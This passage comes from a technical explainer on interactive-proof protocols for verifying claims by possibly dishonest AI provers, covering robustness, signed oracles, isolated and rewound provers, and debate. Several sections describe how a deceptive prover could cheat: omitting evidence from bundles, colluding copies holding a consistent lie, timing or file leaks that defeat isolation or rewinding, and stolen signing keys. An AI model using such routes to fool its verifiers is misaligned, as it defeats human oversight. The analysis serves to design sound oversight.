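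The difference grows if a dishonest company chooses inputs on which the models do badly. The first model's 99.8 percent then no longer applies. The second model may prove far fewer answers, but the verifier still rejects the wrong ones, even if someone secretly replaces the model with one trained to deceive.

The approach requires a sound verifier before training starts. Chen and colleagues note that Amit and her co-authors trained models on computations that already had interactive proofs, so the work shows how to teach a prover but doesn't extend the range of claims a verifier can check. Training models to write Lean proofs likewise relies on an existing verifier, the Lean kernel.

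Later work has tried to train the verifier too, which removes the need for a formal definition of a correct answer. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day studied prover-verifier games in theory and tested them on a graph problem and on checking computer code. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced this verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

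The trained verifier became harder to fool. People working under time limits became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's. A learned verifier has been tested only against the provers its developers could train, so a stronger prover may find mistakes that the verifier accepts. A stronger prover has no advantage against the rule for common divisors, because no pair of numbers makes a wrong answer pass.

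## Claims that depend on human judgement

The sum-check protocol can't handle an expert's verdicts or the results of a laboratory test, because its last step needs a formula that the verifier can evaluate at random numbers. A suitable polynomial exists, but evaluating it takes more verdicts than the verifier can get. For example, if two records are numbered 0 and 1, and the expert's verdicts on them are v₀ and v₁ (with 1 for a breach), the line v₀ + (v₁ − v₀)x passes through both verdicts. Its value at x = 10 is 10v₁ − 9v₀, which the verifier can't compute without both verdicts. The verifier can't ask the expert for this value directly, because there is no record 10 to read. With 10,000 verdicts, the polynomial's value at a random point depends on nearly all of them, and the verifier can get only 100.

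### Results that relativise

A result *relativises* if it still holds when all parties can query any oracle. The theorem that one prover can convince a weak verifier of anything in PSPACE does not relativise, as Guan and colleagues point out. The matching theorem for debate does relativise, because the judge can ask the oracle, here a human expert, about the last disputed point. The debate theorem does assume an honest opponent, though.

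The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has proposed a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is because a verifier can't write out a person's judgement as a circuit.

The rule doesn't apply when a claim has a more exact verifier than a person, such as the program that checked greatest common divisors. Methods that don't relativise are then acceptable, and they are often more powerful. A result that does relativise may still not be useful, because an oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition and its limits but leaves out the limits of the models' own intuition. An honest debater runs into the models' limits when it can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

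### Why some claims need every judgement

No single-prover protocol can save much work on every computation that consults an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved this for a random oracle, whose answer to one question gives no information about its answer to any other. For some computations of t steps, the verifier must make a number of queries that grows at least as fast as t. It could run the whole computation alone with t queries, so a prover reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor. The result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if soundness is only computational.

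The reason can be seen in the company records example, where a single breach makes a firm an offender. Suppose one firm is clean, and a second has the same records except that one, chosen at random, shows a breach. An honest prover can send messages that convince the verifier that the first firm is clean. A dishonest prover for the second firm can run the honest prover's program, feed it the verdict "no breach" for the guilty record, and send exactly the same messages.

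The verifier can notice the difference only if the expert reads the guilty record. As before, with 100 judgements it will almost certainly miss that record. To catch the lie with 99 percent probability, the verifier must have the expert read 9,900 records, as many as it would need without a prover. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the deception takes hardly more computing power than an honest proof.

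Human judgements are more regular than a random oracle. In slides about their theorem, Barbara and colleagues place oracles on a scale from random ones to ones that are easy to learn. If a program can learn to predict an oracle's answers, the verifier can use that program in place of the oracle and ask for an ordinary proof. For example, a program can easily replace an expert who flags every payment above 500 euros to an official. The difficulty remains for judgements that no known program reproduces reliably.

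### Verdicts that survive a few wrong answers

One way to get around the theorem is to stop trying to verify claims that depend on a single answer from the oracle. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose the true verdict on a firm would survive changes to any 5 percent of the 10,000 judgements. A prover that wants the verifier to accept the opposite verdict must then misreport more than 500 records. A simple protocol is enough to catch it:

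1. The prover sends a list of its 10,000 verdicts.
2. A program applies the legal rule to the list and confirms that it gives the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 90 records at random, and the expert reads them.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the expert disagrees with the list on any of the 90.

Each check has at least a 5 percent chance of finding a false entry, so the probability that all 90 miss is at most 0.95^90, or about 1 percent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so a firm with ten million records would also need about 90.

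The table shows how quickly the work grows as a false verdict requires fewer false entries.

| False entries needed, out of 10,000 | Random checks for a 99% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 90 |
| 100 (1%) | about 450 |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 3,700 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,900 |

A budget of 100 judgements therefore covers verdicts that survive changes to about 4.5 percent of the answers or more.

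Chen and colleagues require a computation to be robust on every possible input. A rule with a threshold can't meet that requirement, because some firm will be right at the threshold. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input at hand, but the verifier doesn't know in advance how close a given firm is to the threshold.

The verifier can build a margin into the claim. If a firm counts as an offender at 10 percent, the verifier can clear only firms whose lists show breaches in at most 5 percent of the records. An offender with 10,000 records can then qualify only if its list contains at least 500 false entries, and 90 checks will probably find one. Firms between 5 and 10 percent get no clearance, although they are within the law.

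The prover's list makes this much less work than an ordinary survey. Without a prover, the verifier would have to sample nearly 600 records to tell a 5 percent firm from a 10 percent firm with similar confidence. With the list, the expert only has to find one record on which the prover was wrong.

However, the protocol penalizes honest mistakes heavily. An honest model that predicts the expert's verdict correctly 98 percent of the time would fail at least one of the 90 checks in about 84 percent of cases. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to tell an inaccurate model from a dishonest one.

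### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Random checks work here because the verifier knows all the questions in advance. For example, question 6,412 is always whether record 6,412 shows a breach. Many reviews have no fixed list of questions.

For example, an expert might first decide which payments went to public officials. A program then bundles the payments to each official and asks the expert whether the bundle looks like a bribe. A dishonest prover can leave the most suspicious payment out of a bundle. The expert's answer, "no bribe", then matches the prover's list and is correct for the payments shown, but the question should have included the missing payment.

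A verifier that holds all the first-round answers can rebuild the bundles and notice the missing payment. Chen and colleagues designed their protocols for a verifier that has no time to read all the answers. They use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. The verifier probably rejects a list that is far from every list with the required property, but it may accept a list that lacks the property if it is close to one that has it.

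Robustness makes this weaker guarantee sufficient. If the claimed verdict is false, the true list of questions and answers differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every list that would support it. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover and verifier run a proof of proximity about the true list, to show that it leads to the claimed verdict. At the end, the verifier names the entries it needs to read.
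2. The prover sends those entries.
3. The expert confirms each answer.
4. The prover gives an ordinary interactive proof that the program really would have asked those questions.

The fourth step is possible because the program can work out its questions without the expert. The last two steps together force the prover to send the true entries or risk rejection. The proof of proximity therefore runs on the true list, which is far from any list that supports a false verdict.

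With bundles, the fourth step fails because the program needs expert answers from the first round to work out the questions in the second. Chen and colleagues explain why running another proof of proximity, about the first round, isn't enough to fix this. The second proof shows only that some list close to the true first-round answers produces the bundles that the prover sent. Many lists are that close, and the prover can wait to see which bundles the verifier asks about before choosing a list.

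### Checksums that lock the answers

To stop this, Chen and colleagues have the prover send a *checksum* of each round's answers at the start. This commits the prover to the answers without revealing them in full. For example, suppose the first five answers are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The prover sends two numbers: the sum of the answers, which is 1, and the sum of each answer multiplied by its position, which is 2. If the prover later moves the 1 from the second position to the fifth, the first sum is still 1, but the second becomes 5.

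These two sums are enough if the prover can change at most one answer from the true list. Any two lists it might use then differ in at most two places. If they differ in one place, their first sums differ. If they differ in two places, the differences may cancel in the first sum, but then the second sums differ because the positions do. To allow for up to ρ changes, the prover sends 2ρ numbers, computed in a finite field. Two lists within ρ changes of the true one can't share a checksum, so extra computing power doesn't help the prover, though it might be enough to find collisions in some hash functions.

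The protocol then works backwards. A proof of proximity shows that answers with the promised checksums lead to the verdict. The verifier checks a few of the last round's answers with the expert, and another proof of proximity traces those questions to the round before, using the same checksums. These steps repeat back to the first round, whose questions depend only on the original records, so an ordinary proof can verify them.

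A checksum is shorter than the list of questions and answers it covers only when the list is very long. Chen and colleagues give a formula by which the checksum for a list of ℓ questions and answers can be 4ε log₂ ℓ times as long as the list. For 10,000 questions and an ε of 5 percent, the checksum is about 2.7 times as long, so the verifier might as well take the list. For a million questions and an ε of 0.1 percent, it is only 8 percent as long, but the verifier then needs thousands of expert judgements.

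A less demanding version replaces the checksums with cryptography. The prover commits to the whole list with a hash tree and gives a succinct argument that the program would produce those questions and reach the claimed verdict. The expert then checks 2/ε random entries. If ε is 5 percent, the expert makes 40 checks and misses a false verdict about 13 percent of the time. With 90 checks, this falls to 1 percent.

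The table gives the bounds for all four protocols that Chen and colleagues present, omitting logarithmic factors and the effect of question length. The full computation has input length n, depth D and ℓ oracle queries, arranged in d rounds. In the first two rows, the soundness error is 2^−σ.

| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Messages back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
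| Robust, questions independent of earlier answers | Statistical | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, questions that build on earlier answers | Statistical | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Oracle that is a low-degree polynomial | Computational | n | 1 | Logarithmic |

In the first two protocols, the verifier's time includes the term εℓD, which grows with the number of questions unless ε is very small. The hash tree removes that term but makes soundness depend on the hash function. Guan and colleagues remove the term without cryptography in a protocol that rewinds the prover.

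### Oracles that can answer at any point

The protocol in the table's last row needs no robustness and only one oracle query. It works if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that everyone can query at any point, including points that don't correspond to a real question.

The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question in the computation and F(i) is its answer. If the prover is honest, F(z) equals the oracle's answer to G(z) for every number z, even one that matches no step of the computation. The verifier picks a random number u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and checks that F(u) matches the oracle's answer to G(u). A single false answer makes F differ from the true polynomial, and the two can then agree at only a tiny share of points.

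The impossibility argument fails here because it relies on changing one answer and leaving the rest alone. That can't be done with low-degree polynomials, since two different ones differ almost everywhere.

A human expert can't serve as this kind of oracle, because G(u) is almost never a real record. A database can serve as one because its operator can compute a polynomial through all its entries, but the operator has to process the whole database and the verifier has to trust the result. In the company's case, the expert would first have to judge all 10,000 records. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

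### Signed answers

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) instead have the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

In the company example, the expert judges every record and signs each question together with its answer. The model runs the program on the signed answers, then gives the verifier a succinct argument that it holds validly signed answers that lead to the claimed verdict. The verifier asks the expert only for the public key. This works whether the verdict depends on one record or thousands, because the model needs a genuine signature for every answer it uses.

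Having the expert sign each judgement saves the verifier's time but not the expert's. The expert has to read all 10,000 records, because a model can't predict a signature. In the sampling protocol, the expert reads only 90, because the model can predict the expert's judgements. Signing suits cases where somebody makes every judgement anyway, such as a laboratory that tests every sample, or where many verifiers rely on the same judgements.

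The verifier no longer needs an honest opponent or a robust verdict, but it does need an honest signer. The signer must:

- sign only genuine answers
- keep the signing key secret
- keep the questions private if they contain confidential data, because the signer sees all of them.

A person or a laboratory can sign an answer directly. For a database or an AI model, Chiesa and colleagues suggest trusted hardware that computes the answer and signs it. If a prover steals the key or colludes with the signer, it can support any verdict. Even an honest signature proves only that the expert gave the answer, which may be wrong. The cryptography can use hash functions alone, so the recent results about elliptic curves don't threaten it.

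### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Chiesa and colleagues developed signed oracles to protect confidential data. One of their examples is a drug company whose AI model has designed a molecule. A business partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the company wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. A *zero-knowledge* protocol would convince the partner that the claim is true and reveal nothing else.

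They prove that no such protocol exists for some claims that depend on a random oracle, even if the verifier may do more work than the original computation and even under a much weaker privacy requirement. That requirement allows some information to leak, as long as the verifier can't recover the secret or find another one that would pass.

A prover claims that some molecule passes all the tests, but keeps its structure secret. A dishonest prover can pick a molecule at random and run the honest prover's program as though that molecule had passed. Its messages are then the same as an honest prover's would be if the molecule really did pass. The partner can tell the two cases apart only by testing the molecule, and it can't order the test without knowing the structure. It must therefore either learn the structure or risk accepting a false claim.

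Debate doesn't avoid the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other debater can pool what they learn, and together they are in the same position as the partner. Robustness doesn't ensure privacy either, because each random check puts a real question to the oracle. Signatures do solve the problem, since the partner can confirm that the test results are genuine without submitting the molecule, although the laboratory that signs the results still sees the molecule's structure.

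### Which real tasks are robust

A majority vote can be very robust even when each judgement is unreliable. Guan and colleagues tested this with a classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and is correct about 59 percent of the time. They asked it about many random sets of six pixels from the same image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. In the median case, changing about 30 percent of the answers did not change the result. To reach a soundness error of 2^−40, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries, whether the full vote used 256 sets or 67 million.

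The researchers selected images whose first 256 answers already gave a robustness of at least one eighth, so these figures are not typical of majority votes. In a closer vote, where 52 of 100 experts call a payment a bribe and 48 disagree, changing three answers reverses the result.

A long legal contract is a harder case. Chen and colleagues open their paper with a language model that writes one, in which every passage has to be correct. That task is not robust by their own definition, because a single changed judgement can turn a bad contract into a good one. Suppose 399 clauses are sound and one lets the other side leave without paying. Ninety random checks would reach the bad clause only 22.5 percent of the time. The checks could give good evidence that at least 95 percent of the clauses are sound, but a client needs to know about the other 5 percent too.

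If a reviewer judges 90 of a program's 1,000 functions, the chance of reading the one with a planted back door is 9 percent. For some programs, the verifier can specify exactly what the code must do and ask for a machine-checked proof, which removes the need for judgement. That doesn't work if "safe" has no agreed formal meaning.

Claims about totals and averages are therefore good candidates for these protocols, while claims that nothing is wrong anywhere usually aren't. Much of AI oversight concerns claims that nothing is wrong, since a dishonest model may need only one clause or one function to cause harm. Chen and colleagues list which realistic tasks are robust as an open question.

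### Whether redundancy can create robustness

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that people make mistakes. If one wrong answer could reverse a verdict, they argue, the verdict wouldn't mean much even if every prover were honest. They suggest that many tasks could be made more robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

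A majority vote among experts works well against random mistakes. If each expert is wrong about a record 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of eleven is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time.

Repeating every question does much less against a dishonest prover. With eleven experts per record, the computation has 110,000 answers, and the prover has to misreport six of them, or about 0.005 percent, to hide the breach in record 6,412. With one expert per record, it had to misreport one answer in 10,000, or 0.01 percent. The repetition has therefore made the verdict slightly less robust by the protocols' definition.

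Redundancy creates that kind of robustness only if one fact affects the answers to many different questions, as it does in some laboratory tests. If a laboratory mixes material from a random half of its samples and tests the mixture, one contaminated sample will contaminate about half of all such mixtures. Testing seven random mixtures would then reveal the contamination with a probability above 99 percent, provided the test still works on diluted material. The equivalent for company records would be to ask whether any of 5,000 records shows a breach, and an expert would have to read them all to answer. A bribe might also leave traces in invoices, emails and bank statements, but a careful offender will try to leave as few as possible.

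Adding experts to a majority vote also fails when they are all wrong for the same reason, such as a mistake in a textbook they all relied on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research on aligning AI includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

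A robust verdict can be correct despite some systematic error. If changing up to 5 percent of the answers wouldn't change the verdict, it is still correct when the expert is wrong about up to 500 of the 10,000 records. But a low error rate on ordinary records doesn't guarantee a low rate on these. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, makes this point about debate, where the models can steer the discussion towards questions that people tend to get wrong.

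In the protocols for robust computations, a fixed program chooses the questions, which gives the prover less room to steer, but whoever produces the material being judged still has influence. Suppose an expert misjudges every payment through a shell company and no others, and such payments make up only 1 percent of ordinary records. If a firm sends a fifth of its payments through shell companies, the expert would misjudge 20 percent of its records. A model that writes a contract can also choose wording that lawyers tend to misread.

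A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure the error rate when many questions have no known correct answer. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of better experts spend more time on a sample of the questions. This helps only if the extra effort removes the bias and the sample is drawn from the kind of questions the protocol will ask. The other suggestion was to raise the tolerated error rate until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. The respondent conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate a useful system can tolerate, but people may be wrong more often than that.

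## Isolated provers and rewound provers

An expert's random checks catch a dishonest prover only if the prover settles its list of answers before it learns which entries the verifier will read. A hash function can force this if nobody can break it. Two other methods work even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier can question several provers that cannot communicate, or question one prover repeatedly and erase its memory between questions.

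### Two suspects in separate rooms

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) compares the provers to two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. The suspects can agree on any alibi beforehand, but neither knows what the police are asking the other. If the alibi is false, unexpected questions will probably expose a contradiction.

Ben-Or and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on cryptography. They pointed out that it rested on very few hard problems, such as factoring and the elliptic-curve logarithm, and that earlier results would become unusable if someone solved those problems. They replaced the assumption that these problems are hard with physical separation of the provers.

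For example, suppose the provers want to lock in an answer by committing to a bit m, which is 0 or 1. They share a secret random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 3.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and tells only the first prover the result.
2. The first prover sends m + r for heads or m − r for tails. Since r is random, this doesn't reveal m.
3. Later, the second prover reveals r, and the verifier works out m.

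To turn a 1 into a 0, the second prover would have to report r + 1 if the coin landed heads and r − 1 if it landed tails. It never learned how the coin landed, so it succeeds at most half the time. Ten repetitions reduce its chance of success to about one in a thousand, however much computing power it has.

In this model, both provers may be dishonest. They may share a plan and random numbers, and may be copies of the same AI. The only condition is that neither learns the other's questions. Ben-Or and colleagues also showed that using more than two provers doesn't let the verifier check any further kinds of claim.

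Copies that predict each other can coordinate despite an ordinary ban on communication. This is harmless here because a copy can predict how the other would answer any question, but not which question the other received.

### Colouring a triangle with two colours

Suppose two provers, Alice and Bob, claim they can colour each corner of a triangle red or blue so that no two corners match. This is impossible because there are three corners and only two colours. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) analyses a test that exposes the lie.

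The verifier asks Alice about one corner of the triangle and Bob about either the same corner or the next one round, choosing at random from the six possible pairs of questions. The colours they name must match if the corners are the same and differ otherwise.

Any fixed plan fails on at least one of the six pairs. If Alice and Bob would give different colours for the same corner, they fail when the verifier asks both about it. If they would always agree, they share a single colouring that gives at least two corners the same colour, and they fail when asked about those two. Cheating therefore succeeds with probability at most 5/6. Choosing a plan at random doesn't help, because the chance of success is then an average over fixed plans.

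Alice and Bob can reach a success probability of 5/6 by agreeing on red for corner 1, blue for corner 2 and red for corner 3. They fail only when Alice gets corner 3 and Bob gets corner 1. For a ring with any odd number n of corners, the highest probability of cheating successfully is 1 − 1/(2n).

A single prover that saw both questions would pass every time. It would answer "red, red" when the corners were the same and "red, blue" when they were different, without having a colouring.

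Repeating the test with fresh questions brings the chance of a successful lie below 1 percent after 26 rounds and below 2^−40 after 153. Alice and Bob may talk between rounds, because nothing they learn from earlier rounds helps them predict the next questions. Sending the questions for all rounds at once is riskier, because the error probabilities then don't simply multiply. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed this in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* and withdrew a proof of their own that had assumed otherwise.

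Separated provers can beat the 5/6 limit without exchanging messages if they share entangled particles, whose measurement results can be correlated in ways that no advance plan can reproduce. According to Cleve and colleagues, the best such strategy passes the triangle test 93.3 percent of the time. *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game* (Drmota, Main and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this effect with two entangled atoms about 2 metres apart. In another of Cleve and colleagues' examples, entanglement raises the provers' maximum success rate from 17/18 to 100 percent. Models on ordinary computers have no entangled particles to share, so this isn't a practical problem when verifying their answers.

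### What isolated provers can and can't prove

In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that isolated provers can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in NEXP, the class of claims whose proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Fortnow and colleagues had already shown that isolated provers can't prove claims beyond this class to such a verifier. The combined result is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs.

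For example, a short rule might describe a network of 2^100 points, and the provers might claim that three colours are enough to colour it. Nobody could send or read the whole colouring. Asking about a few random points isn't enough, because the colouring might be wrong in only one place. As in the sum-check protocol, the provers therefore have to express the colouring as a polynomial, which spreads any error over many points.

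A single prover can prove only claims in PSPACE, a class thought to be smaller than NEXP, because it can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. With two provers, the verifier can prevent this by asking the first prover all its questions, then asking the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover hears only one question, so its answer to each possible question is fixed in advance. If the first prover's answer to any of k questions differs from the second's fixed answer, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/k. Babai and colleagues attribute the whole jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the difference between fixed and adaptive answers.

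However, MIP = NEXP doesn't relativise, so it fails for some claims that depend on an oracle, such as an expert. Fortnow and colleagues constructed an oracle that answers yes or no about every string of letters, and considered the claim that it answers yes for all strings of a given length. The verifier can check only a few of these strings, so there is always one it will probably miss. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) showed that multi-prover proofs have the same limitation for almost all oracles.

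In the company records example, two copies can agree, before they are isolated, to call record 6,412 clean. Their answers will then be consistent. Isolation exposes lies through contradictions between provers, so it can't expose a consistent lie about an expert's opinion. The verifier still has to check the list with the expert.

### Cross-examination in debate

Debaters can exploit ambiguous words. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three lie between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). She has counted 5 twice, but she can defend either count by saying that "between" includes the endpoints.

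In 2019, researchers at OpenAI developed *cross-examination* to deal with this. Bob can ask a copy of Alice from before he chose which half to attack whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second half contains only one prime, and Bob attacks that half. If it answers yes, he asks about the first half too, and can then show that the halves overlap. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Alice therefore has to settle the details of her argument in advance, as isolated provers do.

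Cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Unlike MIP = NEXP, this result relativises, so it also covers claims that depend on human judgement. But it again relies on the assumption that the provers compete and that one of them argues for the truth.

That assumption is needed because polynomials can't spread an error in the expert's verdicts over many questions, so somebody has to know which question to ask. If Alice and Bob both want the verifier to believe the firm is clean, neither will cross-examine the other about record 6,412.

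Training may also be difficult because each debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent's copies while staying consistent with its own copies. The researchers who developed cross-examination suspected that such a game has no equilibrium. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open question whether cross-examination or other multi-prover techniques could be added to prover-estimator debate.

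### Rewinding a single prover

Guan and colleagues use saved copies of a model without an opponent. In a *rewindable interactive proof*, the verifier saves the prover's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks another. This isolates the prover from its earlier answer, because it has no memory of the first question when it answers the second.

In the triangle test, a rewound prover always gives the same answer about the same corner, provided the saved state includes the source of its random choices, so its answers form a single colouring. The verifier doesn't need to ask about the same corner twice and can just ask about both ends of a random side. At least one of the three sides has ends of the same colour, so a lie succeeds with probability at most 2/3, compared with 5/6 for two isolated provers.

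Guan and colleagues prove that the verifier can turn any multi-prover proof into a rewindable one with the same soundness error. A rewindable proof can also be turned into a multi-prover one, but if the original error is δ and the verifier asks q questions, the guaranteed error rises to 1 − (1 − δ)/q. For an original error of 1/3 and 100 questions, the guaranteed error is 99.3 percent, and the verifier would need about 165 repetitions to reduce it to 1/3 again. Rewinding can therefore prove the same claims as isolation with far less work.

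### The protocol

The protocol checks robust computations, whose output survives changes to a small fraction ε of the expert's answers. Before the first review, the verifier reads the program that defines the review and stores a representation of it, which it can reuse for every firm. For each firm, the protocol then works as follows:

1. The prover runs the review and writes down every expert answer it claims, along with every intermediate result. It encodes this record as a longer string and keeps it. The encoding ensures that the strings for any two different records differ in many places.
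2. The prover proves that its string is close to the encoding of a valid run that produces the claimed verdict. For this, it computes further long strings in response to the verifier's random numbers.
3. Whenever the verifier wants to read a symbol of a string, it restores the prover to the moment when the prover had just fixed that string, and asks for that symbol alone.
4. The verifier picks some of the expert questions at random. With the prover's help, it recovers each question and its claimed answer from the encoded record.
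5. The expert answers these questions, and the verifier accepts only if every check succeeds.

The third step stops the prover from changing a string to suit the question. This makes it much easier to handle reviews in which later questions depend on earlier answers, such as those that bundle payments by official. The prover has to decide which payments to leave out before it knows which bundle the verifier will ask about.

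A false verdict can be accepted in three ways. The proof that the run was valid can fail to expose an invalid run, with probability at most 1/12. The recovered questions and answers can differ from the encoded ones, also with probability at most 1/12. The expert's checks can all miss the false entries, with probability at most 1/6. The total probability of accepting a false verdict is therefore at most 1/3.

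For a program with n input bits, m output bits and S operations, the theorem gives these guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

- Completeness: an honest prover always gets a correct output accepted.
- Soundness: a prover that the verifier can rewind gets a false output accepted with probability at most 1/3, whatever its computing power.
- Expert judgements: 1/ε.
- Verifier's time: n + m + 1/ε, after preparation that takes n + m + S once per program.
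- Prover's time: n + m + S + 1/ε.

If ε is 5 percent, the expert makes 36 judgements. To reduce the error, the verifier can repeat the whole protocol or make each check stricter. If the expert makes 90 judgements, which is within the verifier's budget of 100, and the other two checks are also made stricter, the total error falls to about 1 percent.

In the protocols that Chen and colleagues designed without cryptography, the verifier's time can grow with the number of expert questions, but here it doesn't, apart from the preparation and logarithmic factors. Rewinding doesn't remove the need for robustness, so the protocol still can't establish that none of the 10,000 records shows a breach.

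### The experiments

Guan and colleagues timed the protocol on their majority votes about handwritten digits, running it once per image with a soundness error of 2^−40. The table gives medians over about 50 images. Direct evaluation means looking up every classifier answer and counting the votes.

| Answers in the full vote | Answers the verifier checked | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time, relative to direct | Prover's time, relative to direct |
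|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2^16 (about 66,000) | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 76 | 238 microseconds | 4.0 times | 65 times |
| 2^24 (about 17 million) | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 2^26 (about 67 million) | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier was slower than direct evaluation until the vote reached about seven million answers. That comparison understates the possible savings, because every answer came from a precomputed table. If each answer instead required a $10 human judgement, evaluating the largest vote directly would cost $671 million, while the verifier's 80 checks would cost $800.

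However, the verifier didn't need a prover for this task. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it could have estimated each majority by sampling about as many answers as it checked. A prover becomes useful when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these programs did neither. The researchers also picked the pixels at random, but a dishonest prover might choose misleading ones.

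A second experiment compared rewinding with cryptography on an ordinary computation that needs no expert. Flock, a leading succinct argument, proves that someone has computed a large batch of hashes correctly. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying proof but replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, cutting its time on the largest batch from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

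Part of the gain came from not hashing the long proof strings, which also let the prover leave parts of them unfinished until the verifier asked for them. The rest came from using 40-bit security instead of Flock's 128-bit security, which was possible because the verifier sees every attempt by a rewound prover.

These experiments measured the computing resources used with conventional programs, not language models, as provers. They also assumed that saving and restoring the prover used no resources. A large language model may have a lot of state to copy, and the verifier has to restore that state before every query.

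### When isolation fails

The soundness guarantee no longer holds if a cheating prover can use storage that the verifier doesn't restore. For a language model without tools, the state is little more than the conversation so far, so restoring it is simple. An agent may also have files, a notebook, a web connection or access to other agents. If it can save "the verifier asked about bundle 17" through any of these and retrieve the note after a restore, it is no longer isolated. If a model keeps learning during use, the verifier would also have to restore its old weights.

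The expert or database can also carry information. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function, whose answer to one question doesn't depend on earlier questions. A human expert who tells the prover "you asked me that already" doesn't fit this definition, nor does a search engine that shows recent searches. The verifier can avoid the problem by letting the prover gather all its answers, then cutting off its access to the oracle before the questioning starts.

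Timing is another possible channel between separate provers. Alice could delay her answer by one second whenever she gets corner 3. If the verifier waits for her answer before questioning Bob, Bob can detect the delay with a clock. Babai and colleagues deal with this by fixing the time of every message in advance.

Even a small leak between the provers can let them cheat undetected. With their usual colouring, Alice and Bob fail the triangle test only when she has corner 3 and he has corner 1. If she can send him one bit indicating whether she has corner 3, he can answer blue instead of red for corner 1 when she does, and they pass every time.

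A very small soundness error gives some protection against leaks. If Alice can send Bob at most b bits, the two could instead guess those bits in advance and be right with probability 2^−b. The leak can therefore multiply the chance of a successful lie by at most 2^b. With an error of 2^−40, a 20-bit leak raises that chance to at most about one in a million, but a shared file of a few kilobytes removes this protection.

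### Trusting a machine or a hash function

Isolation, rewinding and hash trees all stop a prover from changing its answers after it hears the question, but each requires a different kind of trust.

| Method | What must be true | Holds against unlimited computing power | Control the verifier needs over the provers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated provers | No information about the questions passes between them | Yes | Enough to block every channel |
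| Rewound prover | Every restore is complete | Yes | Enough to save and restore everything the prover can use |
| Hash tree | Nobody can find two lists with the same fingerprint | No | None |

A company that trains a model and runs it on its own computers is well placed to rewind it. An outside customer who reaches the model over the internet can't tell whether the provider restored it, and the provider's promise to restore it gives little assurance if the provider wants the false verdict accepted. Guan and colleagues mention trusted hardware as one setting where rewinding is possible, but the customer then has to trust the hardware.

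The hash tree suits that customer better because it lets the model run anywhere and remember everything. Its weakness is that someone may discover an attack on the hash function and keep it secret. A customer has no way to inspect a hash function for unknown attacks. With an isolated or rewound prover, engineers can look for open network connections and files that survive a restore, although they may miss some.

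A verifier that controls the machine can also combine the two methods by having the prover commit to its strings with a hash tree, then rewinding the prover before each question. To change an answer, the prover would need both a leak and a way to break the hash function, so an undiscovered flaw in one method would not be enough. The combination would be slower than rewinding alone, which needs no hashes.

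## What a sound protocol leaves open

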